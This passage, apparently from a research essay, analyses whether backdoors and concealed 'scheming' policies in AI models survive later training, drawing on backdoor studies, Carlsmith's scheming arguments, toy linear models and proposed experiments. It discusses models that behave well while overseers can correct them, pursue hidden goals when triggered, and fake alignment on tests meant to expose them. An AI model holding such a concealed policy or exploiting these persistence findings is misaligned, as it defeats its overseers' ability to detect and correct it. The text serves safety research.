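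Overlap alone would predict the opposite result, with more damage to the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. The remaining error may help explain the discrepancy. The models in *Sleeper Agents* already behaved well without the trigger, so a lot of the safety data gave them little to correct, however similar it was. The two datasets in Lin's experiment also may not have been far apart, because both consisted of coding problems. The researchers did not measure the distance and tested only one level of similarity, so the experiment can't show whether similarity caused the loss.

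### Replacing one implanted behaviour with another

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, based on 115 runs. It tests a defence for people who suspect that a model contains a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The defender implants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. The model was an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 agent with tools such as email and file storage. The first backdoor worked on almost 100% of triggered inputs and never without the trigger.

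Implanting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of runs, meaning that the first then worked at most 5% of the time. In about 19% of runs, the old trigger still had an effect but now set off the new backdoor's action. The first backdoor survived fully in about 15% of runs and partially in about 10%. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining cases, and in 35 of 40 runs the first backdoor worked less than 5% of the time at the end. In models that contained several backdoors, training against one known backdoor removed 52 of the other 60.

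The study used four types of trigger, based on location, network address, language and formality of style. When both backdoors had the same type of trigger, such as two different cities, installing the second always erased or rerouted the first. The first persisted only when the types differed.

This fits the prediction for similar features with conflicting readouts. However, the researchers trained the model to produce the same announcement whenever it recognized any trigger of a given type, so backdoors of one type shared a step by design. Naturally similar behaviours might overlap less. In addition, about half of the second backdoor's training data was ordinary tool use, which may have caused some of the loss by itself.

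The study compared only two levels of similarity, same type and different type, so it could not detect a peak at intermediate similarity. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) has the same limitation. It sorts eight backdoors into four classes, such as a pair that changes the output language, and tracks the other seven as it removes each one.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model can stop acting on a trigger while still recognizing it. One method of removing the second backdoor taught the model to announce the trigger and then decline the action. All three models they checked for this kept announcing the trigger every time. They also examined one model's internal activity after the defence had removed the first backdoor. Words related to the old trigger were still among the ten that some middle layers promoted most strongly, although the final output was harmless.

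*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors from pretraining can also survive later training. One of its two backdoor designs survived every stage of clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, left this backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered it modestly. The other design was much weaker. The success rate grew with model size, and the affected models scored almost the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at 4 billion weights after pretraining).

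Larger models kept implanted behaviours better in *Sleeper Agents* and in the pretraining experiment, but lost safety behaviour faster in the work of Ji and colleagues. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the later training differed. Ji and colleagues trained directly against the safe behaviour, whereas the clean post-training in the pretraining experiment had no triggered examples to correct. The findings are not evidence about the effect of similarity, because none of the three studies varied it along with model size.

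### Which comparisons could show a peak

| Study | How similarity varied | Could a peak appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Cosine between function vectors, across existing tasks | Possibly, but the tasks may not span the range |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Three selections of safety data | Only a large one |
| Ji and colleagues | Opposed data only | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not varied deliberately | No |
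| Lin and colleagues | One pair of datasets | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Same or different type of trigger | No |

The two studies that tested more than two levels of similarity found effects in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues found more forgetting when tasks were less similar, whereas Hsiung and colleagues found more unsafe behaviour when tasks were more similar. Hsiung and colleagues also relied on last-layer activity, which Jiang and colleagues found uninformative.

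Hsiung and colleagues recorded activity at the end of each response, so their cosine reflects both the prompt and the answer. Jiang and colleagues recorded it at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. Fine-tuning on summaries also conflicts with refusing a request, but it need not conflict with answering a common-sense question. Either difference could reverse the trend, and an experiment would have to vary prompt similarity and answer similarity separately to find out which one does.

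## Where an aligned-looking policy and a concealed policy would fall

An aligned-looking policy is the behaviour that a model shows on its training inputs and that its overseers approve. A concealed policy serves a different objective, and the model shows it only under some condition, called the trigger. No published experiment appears to have varied the similarity of two such policies and measured how much of one survives training on the other. Any placement of them on the forgetting curve is therefore an inference from backdoor experiments, linear models and arguments about how goals form.

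The closest measurement comes from an image classifier. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave a ResNet a backdoor that made it assign a fixed category to any CIFAR-10 photograph with a small sticker-like pattern on it. The network trained for 10 passes on data that included such photographs, then for 100 passes on clean photographs alone. Its accuracy on clean photographs rose from 73% to 91%, and the pattern still triggered the fixed category every time.

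The researchers also measured the angle between the two tasks' gradients, the directions in which each task would move the weights. It was 70.7° after the first stage and 72.6° after the second, and they count about 70° as perpendicular in a deep network. They prove that, if the network behaves like a linear model, clean training that moves the weights exactly at right angles to the backdoor's gradient cannot change the backdoor's output.

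An angle of 72.6° still leaves some overlap, and a success rate can hide a partial loss. In the one-example linear model, the gradient points along the input. If that model first learns to answer −1 to a triggered input and then +1 to an ordinary input 72.6° away, the later training shifts the triggered output from −1 to −0.61. A test that checks only whether the output is negative would still score the backdoor at 100%, as it would at any angle above about 52°. The sticker's perfect score is therefore possible even if the two policies overlap moderately.

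### Backdoors and planners

A backdoored network contains two rules, and a trigger determines which one it follows. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger was the year stated in the prompt. Each rule has its own inputs and answers, so researchers can treat the rules as tasks A and B and measure how much training on one damages performance on the other.

A planner would be different because it would not need a second rule. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He considers models that pursue goals coherently and understand how their developers train them, and gives a subjective probability of about 25% that such a model would scheme if developers used standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. A scheming model would use the same knowledge and planning to produce approved answers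 while its developers can still correct it, and to do something else once an opportunity arises. It differs from an aligned model only in its goal, so whether it forgets the concealed policy depends on whether further training changes that goal.

According to what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, training would leave a model's goal alone once the model is trying to score well in training, for whatever reason. He notes that the researcher Evan Hubinger has appealed to something close to it. The model's goal already leads it to do what training rewards, so changing the goal could only lower the score. In the terms of the linear models, the goal has no remaining error, and gradient descent improves the model's skills instead.

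Carlsmith doubts that goals would be so stable, because the argument assumes that a model's goals are separate from its skills. He imagines an altruist with no interest in bricks who agrees to stack them for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking than expected. The altruist stacks as well as possible so that the machine won't change anything else, but could still end up loving well-stacked bricks and hating badly stacked ones. The equivalent in a network would be a goal that shares features with the skills, so that corrections to the skills also change the goal.

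Carlsmith reports another objection, from Katja Grace, that applies even if goals and skills are separate. A model that wants to make paperclips and a model that wants to make staples would both score well in training to gain power later. Training would not favor either goal, so the goal could drift. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip-maximizer that expected to become a staple-maximizer would not bother to use this strategy, but he accepts that many models might tolerate smaller changes, such as coming to want only blue paperclips.

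The two objections predict different changes to the goal. Shared features would pull it towards whatever training rewards, while drift could change it to any other goal that scores equally well. Carlsmith argues by analogy and thought experiment and does not measure the size of either effect.

### Four possible placements

Near-identical policies would share knowledge, skills and outputs on almost every input. A planner fits this description during training, because its approved answers are the ones an aligned model would give. Training either policy should therefore improve the other. For example, further training in programming would also make the concealed policy more capable.

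Some backdoors also lie close to an approved policy. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a trigger makes a language model answer harmful requests. In a late layer, the model's activity on triggered harmful requests was closer to its activity on harmless requests than on harmful requests without the trigger. The model seems to process the triggered request as harmless and answer it as usual, so further training on ordinary helpful answers should preserve the backdoor. But the backdoor is far from the part of the aligned-looking policy that refuses harmful requests.

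Opposed policies would use the same features but give contradictory answers once the trigger appears. If they share output weights, this is the worst case for retention. Hiratani's model gives a forgetting of 2 for identical features with unrelated readouts. It does not cover contradictory readouts, for which the one-example model gives 4.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this weakness to remove backdoors. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the removal training as three successive tasks. Assuming lazy training, they derive that the removal task should push the weights back along the direction the backdoor moved them, without disturbing the clean task. In practice, this requires training the network on inputs that trigger the backdoor, paired with the correct answers.

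The results on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, fit the prediction. The table gives averages over ten backdoors in a ResNet. In the idealized case, the defender has the real triggered images and their correct labels, which the other defenders lack. The last column shows how often the backdoor worked after an attacker fine-tuned the repaired network on one to five triggered images and about 20 clean ones.

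| Defence | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success | Success after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 98.6% | – |
| Idealized | 38.7% | 0% | 4.2% |
| An existing method, BTI-DBF | 40.0% | 2.4% | 76.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, attacker's label known | 33.7% | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, attacker's label unknown | 36.3% | 4.4% | 31.9% |

The same brief retraining largely fails to create a backdoor in networks that never had one, so where the backdoor returned, the weights must have kept much of it. Removing the backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean inputs, perhaps because the two policies shared features, although fine-tuning on a small clean dataset could explain some of the loss. Ordinary training would not have the same effect, because its data contains no triggered inputs and the two policies never conflict.

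Unrelated policies would not interfere with each other, but this requires a trigger that occupies directions ordinary inputs don't use. Gaperon, a language model with 8 billion weights, comes close to meeting this condition. Its pretraining data included a harmless backdoor, in which a phrase of nine Latin tokens (words or pieces of words) makes the model switch from English to French. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the first 10 to 20% of the layers assemble the trigger. In the middle layers, its signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that normally marks French. But the model still writes French, so the signal must eventually reach the output weights that ordinary French uses.

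Policies of intermediate similarity would share some of their components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads that matter for the triggers in Gaperon models with those that matter for language in ordinary text. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Two sets of ten heads with that overlap would share three to six. The trigger thus looks unrelated to ordinary French when one compares directions in the middle layers, but partly related when one compares heads.

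How similar the two policies are can also depend on the stage of processing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, to study triggers that make a model switch languages. The features that detect a trigger were distinct from those that change the language, and the trigger worked through language mechanisms the model already had. A concealed policy could therefore be nearly unrelated to the approved one where the network detects the trigger, and nearly identical where it acts on the trigger.

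If the triggered answer contradicts the approved one, forgetting in the one-example model keeps rising with feature overlap and is greatest when the features are identical. Partial overlap alone therefore does not put the two policies at the peak of the forgetting curve.

### When there is no error to correct

Evidence from backdoors suggests that overlap with the clean task isn't enough to erase a concealed policy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that existing defences were particularly likely to fail on the backdoors that overlapped more with the clean task, meaning those whose gradients were less perpendicular to the clean task's. For instance, a variation they call label-specific poisoning reduced the angle between the two gradients for sticker backdoors and made these backdoors more resistant to one defence.

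Forgetting also requires error for training to correct, and a model with an aligned-looking policy has very little because it already gives approved answers. By the lemma of Ramasesh and colleagues, further training on those answers can therefore hardly change the concealed ones, however large the overlap.

An invented example with two weights shows the effect. An ordinary input, (1, 0), has the approved answer +1, and a triggered input at 45° to it has the concealed answer −1. Only the weights w = (1, −2.414) give both answers. The model then trains to convergence on one new input, whose approved answer is +1. This changes the triggered output by the error on the new input (+1 minus the model's output before this training) multiplied by the overlap (the cosine of the angle between the new input and the triggered one).

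| Angle of the further input | Output before training | Error | Overlap with the triggered input | New triggered output | New ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.82 | −0.64 | 1.43 |
| 20° | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.20 | 1.83 |
| 45° | −1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2.41 |
| −20° | 1.77 | −0.77 | 0.42 | −1.32 | 0.28 |
| −45° | 2.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

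At 0° the further input is the ordinary input. It overlaps strongly with the triggered input, but training on it changes nothing because the model already answers it correctly. At −45° the error is large, but the further input doesn't overlap with the triggered one, so the concealed answer survives. Training erases that answer only when the further input sets off the concealed policy at least partly, as it does at 10° and 20°, or completely, as it does at 45°. At −20° the model's output is too high, and lowering it makes the concealed answer stronger.

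Training on the further input also disturbs the ordinary output, so a developer would keep the ordinary input in the data. If training alternates between the inputs at 0° and 10°, the triggered output climbs steadily, turns positive after about 28 passes over the pair, and eventually reaches 0.77. Two slightly different approved examples are enough here because they determine both of the model's weights. In a larger model, the trigger could tilt the input towards a third direction that no approved example uses. Training on approved examples would then never change the weight for that direction, and the concealed answer would stay at −1.

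The variety of the approved data and the breadth of the trigger therefore both matter. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors*, many variations of the trigger words, in many positions, also set off the backdoor. A broad trigger is more likely to overlap with the later data, and where it does, the model would give an answer that training can correct.

### Weight decay, noise and reinforcement learning

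Concealed behaviour may erode even when there is no error to correct, because weight decay gradually shrinks any weight that the data does not restore. In the two-weight example, suppose each step shrinks the weights by 0.01% and training on the ordinary input keeps the first weight at 1. The second weight fades from −2.414 towards 0. The triggered output turns positive after about 8,800 steps and approaches 0.71, so the model eventually extends the approved answer to the triggered input.

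If the trigger is perpendicular to the ordinary input, the weights start at (1, −1). After 8,800 steps the triggered output is −0.41, and it fades towards 0 without turning positive. Decay would have the least effect on a planner whose concealed policy depends mostly on skills that approved tasks also require, since the data keeps restoring those weights. In Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' experiment, any decay or noise during 100 passes over clean data was too weak to stop the sticker from working. Results for language models are less consistent, since ordinary fine-tuning did remove the random key in Gemini Nano.

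Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the claim that there is nothing to correct. It uses a reward in place of the right answer, and a typical update strengthens an output in proportion to how far the reward exceeded what was expected, much like the machine in Carlsmith's desert. Expectations are rarely exact, so updates continue even when the model behaves well. In the two-weight example, an update that raises the ordinary output from 1 to 1.2 also moves the triggered output from −1 to −0.86, and an equal update in the opposite direction moves it back. Random updates therefore tend to cancel out, but updates that consistently strengthen the ordinary output would weaken the concealed answer.

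Reinforcement learning experiments confirm that agents forget, but they do not isolate this effect. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learned four parking manoeuvres in order from perpendicular to parallel, and then in the opposite order. Agents trained with two of the three learning methods forgot after the switches in both orders. Those trained with the third kept their performance for as long as the replay buffer held enough examples of the old manoeuvres. Each new manoeuvre gave the agents many mistakes to correct, whereas further training on behaviour that overseers already approve would not.

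In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), agents switched between tasks while the safety constraints stayed the same. With every method, they broke the constraints more often at the start of a task. So agents can get worse at meeting a fixed requirement when the task around it changes. A change of task could likewise disrupt either a concealed goal or the approved behaviour.

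Scheming might also add some error of its own because, as Carlsmith points out, a schemer has to spend effort reasoning about its training and checking for opportunities. If that error is large enough for gradient descent to act on, training would favour a model that does the same work without scheming. Carlsmith suggests that developers might increase the error by putting models under more time pressure.

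### Which policy comes first

The table of two-weight results starts from a model that already has both policies, but strict sequential training would not produce such a model at that angle. If the model learns the triggered answer first and then trains only on the ordinary input, the triggered output moves from −1 to +0.21, so the approved training erases the concealed policy. In the reverse order, the ordinary output moves from +1 to −0.21, so training on the concealed policy destroys the approved behaviour, which would be easy to notice. Policies that overlap this much and contradict each other can coexist only if the model trains on both together or alternates between them.

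Backdoors are commonly trained jointly with the clean task, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe this joint training as a sequence in which the backdoor comes first. They found that a network training on clean and triggered photographs together learned the backdoor within the first 10 passes through the data and the clean task much more slowly.

Zhu and colleagues tested both orders with a sticker backdoor on CIFAR-10. When the network trained for 20 passes on the triggered photographs and then for 80 on the clean ones, the backdoor's success rate stayed stable. When it learned the clean task first, it then quickly acquired the backdoor without losing much clean accuracy. The researchers conclude that the order makes no real difference. However, the clean stage contained 1% of the triggered photographs when it came second, and the backdoor stage contained 10% of the clean ones. Replaying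 even a few earlier examples can prevent a lot of forgetting, so the experiment provides little evidence about training without replay.

The earlier experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested only one order, with no triggered photographs in the second stage. In the reverse order without replay, a network would see only triggered photographs in the second stage, all with the same label. It could then reduce its error by giving that label to every photograph, which would ruin its performance on the clean task.

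Carlsmith's routes to scheming also come in both orders. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal before it understands its training. Training penalizes that goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward, so there is an error to correct and the results on forgetting apply. Once the model understands its training and starts to play along, most of that error disappears. The concealed goal is therefore most exposed before then, and Carlsmith suggests that developers could use this period for more intensive adversarial training.

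In the other route, the model starts out behaving well, and training turns it into a schemer because that is an easy way to raise its score. The approved outputs hardly change, so treating the two policies as near-identical tasks predicts little forgetting of the approved behaviour. A developer who watched only the outputs would see at most a small improvement.

### The choice of inputs to compare

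Where the two policies fall depends on the inputs researchers use to measure similarity. For a planner, the policies are almost identical on training inputs. They might be opposed on inputs that offer a real opportunity to gain power, but training may never include such inputs.

Even for known triggers, a high overlap can be misleading. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) added a defensive trigger to the training data so that it would merge with an attacker's. The paper used principal angles to compare the directions in which the two triggers shifted the model's activity, and found some overlap for every kind of attack. As a control, it also tested harmless changes to the prompts. For some rare-word triggers, a harmless change shifted the model's outputs about as much in the same direction as the defensive trigger did. Part of the apparent similarity between triggers may therefore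 arise because any small edit to a prompt has similar effects.

A better measure would track the trigger's own effect. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) takes inputs that the model classifies correctly and averages their features at one layer, first without the trigger and then with it. It subtracts the first average from the second and scales the result to length 1. Recomputing this direction after further training shows whether the trigger still affects the features in the same way, but this requires knowing the trigger.

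### Experiments that could tell the placements apart

The table's predictions assume that further training includes some errors to correct but no triggered inputs. Without errors to correct, the concealed policy should survive at every placement, apart from the effects of decay and noise.

| Placement | Concealed policy first, approved training second | Approved policy first, concealed training second |
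|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | Concealed policy survives and becomes more capable | Approved behaviour survives |
| Opposed | Concealed policy weakens sharply if later inputs use the same features | Approved behaviour suffers and the concealed policy becomes visible |
| Unrelated | Concealed policy survives even large corrections | Approved behaviour survives |
| Intermediate | Concealed policy weakens in part | Approved behaviour suffers in part |

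A concealed policy survives later training both when it is nearly identical to the aligned-looking policy and when it is unrelated to it, so survival alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A test of skill could distinguish them. Training the model to program better on ordinary tasks should also improve the code it writes under the trigger if the policies are nearly identical, but should leave that code unchanged if they are unrelated.

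To test the predictions for backdoors, researchers would need to vary overlap and remaining error separately. A backdoor that switches the output language would work well because it is harmless and software can identify the language. Researchers could train several copies of one model, each with a different trigger, ranging from a nonsense phrase to a common topic. At the end of the prompt, before the answer can influence the measurement, they would measure how much each trigger overlaps with ordinary prompts.

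Each copy would then continue training on the same ordinary prompts in two versions. In the first, the answers would be samples from the copy itself, so the average correction would be zero. In the second, they would be new answers that the copy tends to get wrong. If overlap alone erased concealed behaviour, the copies with the greatest overlap would lose it in both versions. If forgetting needs both overlap and a nonzero average correction, they would lose it only in the second. The researchers would have to record the probability of the triggered response, because the success rate can stay at 100% while that probability falls. Briefly retraining each copy on a few triggered examples, and doing the same with a copy that never had a backdoor, would show how much of the behaviour the weights had kept. Repeating the experiment in the reverse order, without replay, would fill the gap that Zhu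 and colleagues left.

A planner would need a different test, because nobody can add its trigger to a prompt. Researchers could give a model a goal and train it further on tasks where pursuing that goal and pleasing its overseers call for the same actions. They would then offer it choices where the two call for different actions, and repeat the procedure with many random seeds. If goals crystallize, the further training should not change the choices. If goals share features with skills, the choices should shift towards what training rewarded, in much the same way in every run. If goals float, different runs should end with different goals even though the approved behaviour is identical.

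Such a test works only if the model's choices reveal its goal. Carlsmith warns that schemers would pretend to be aligned on tests designed to expose their motives. A model that recognized the test might therefore hide its goal, and the researchers could mistake concealment for forgetting.
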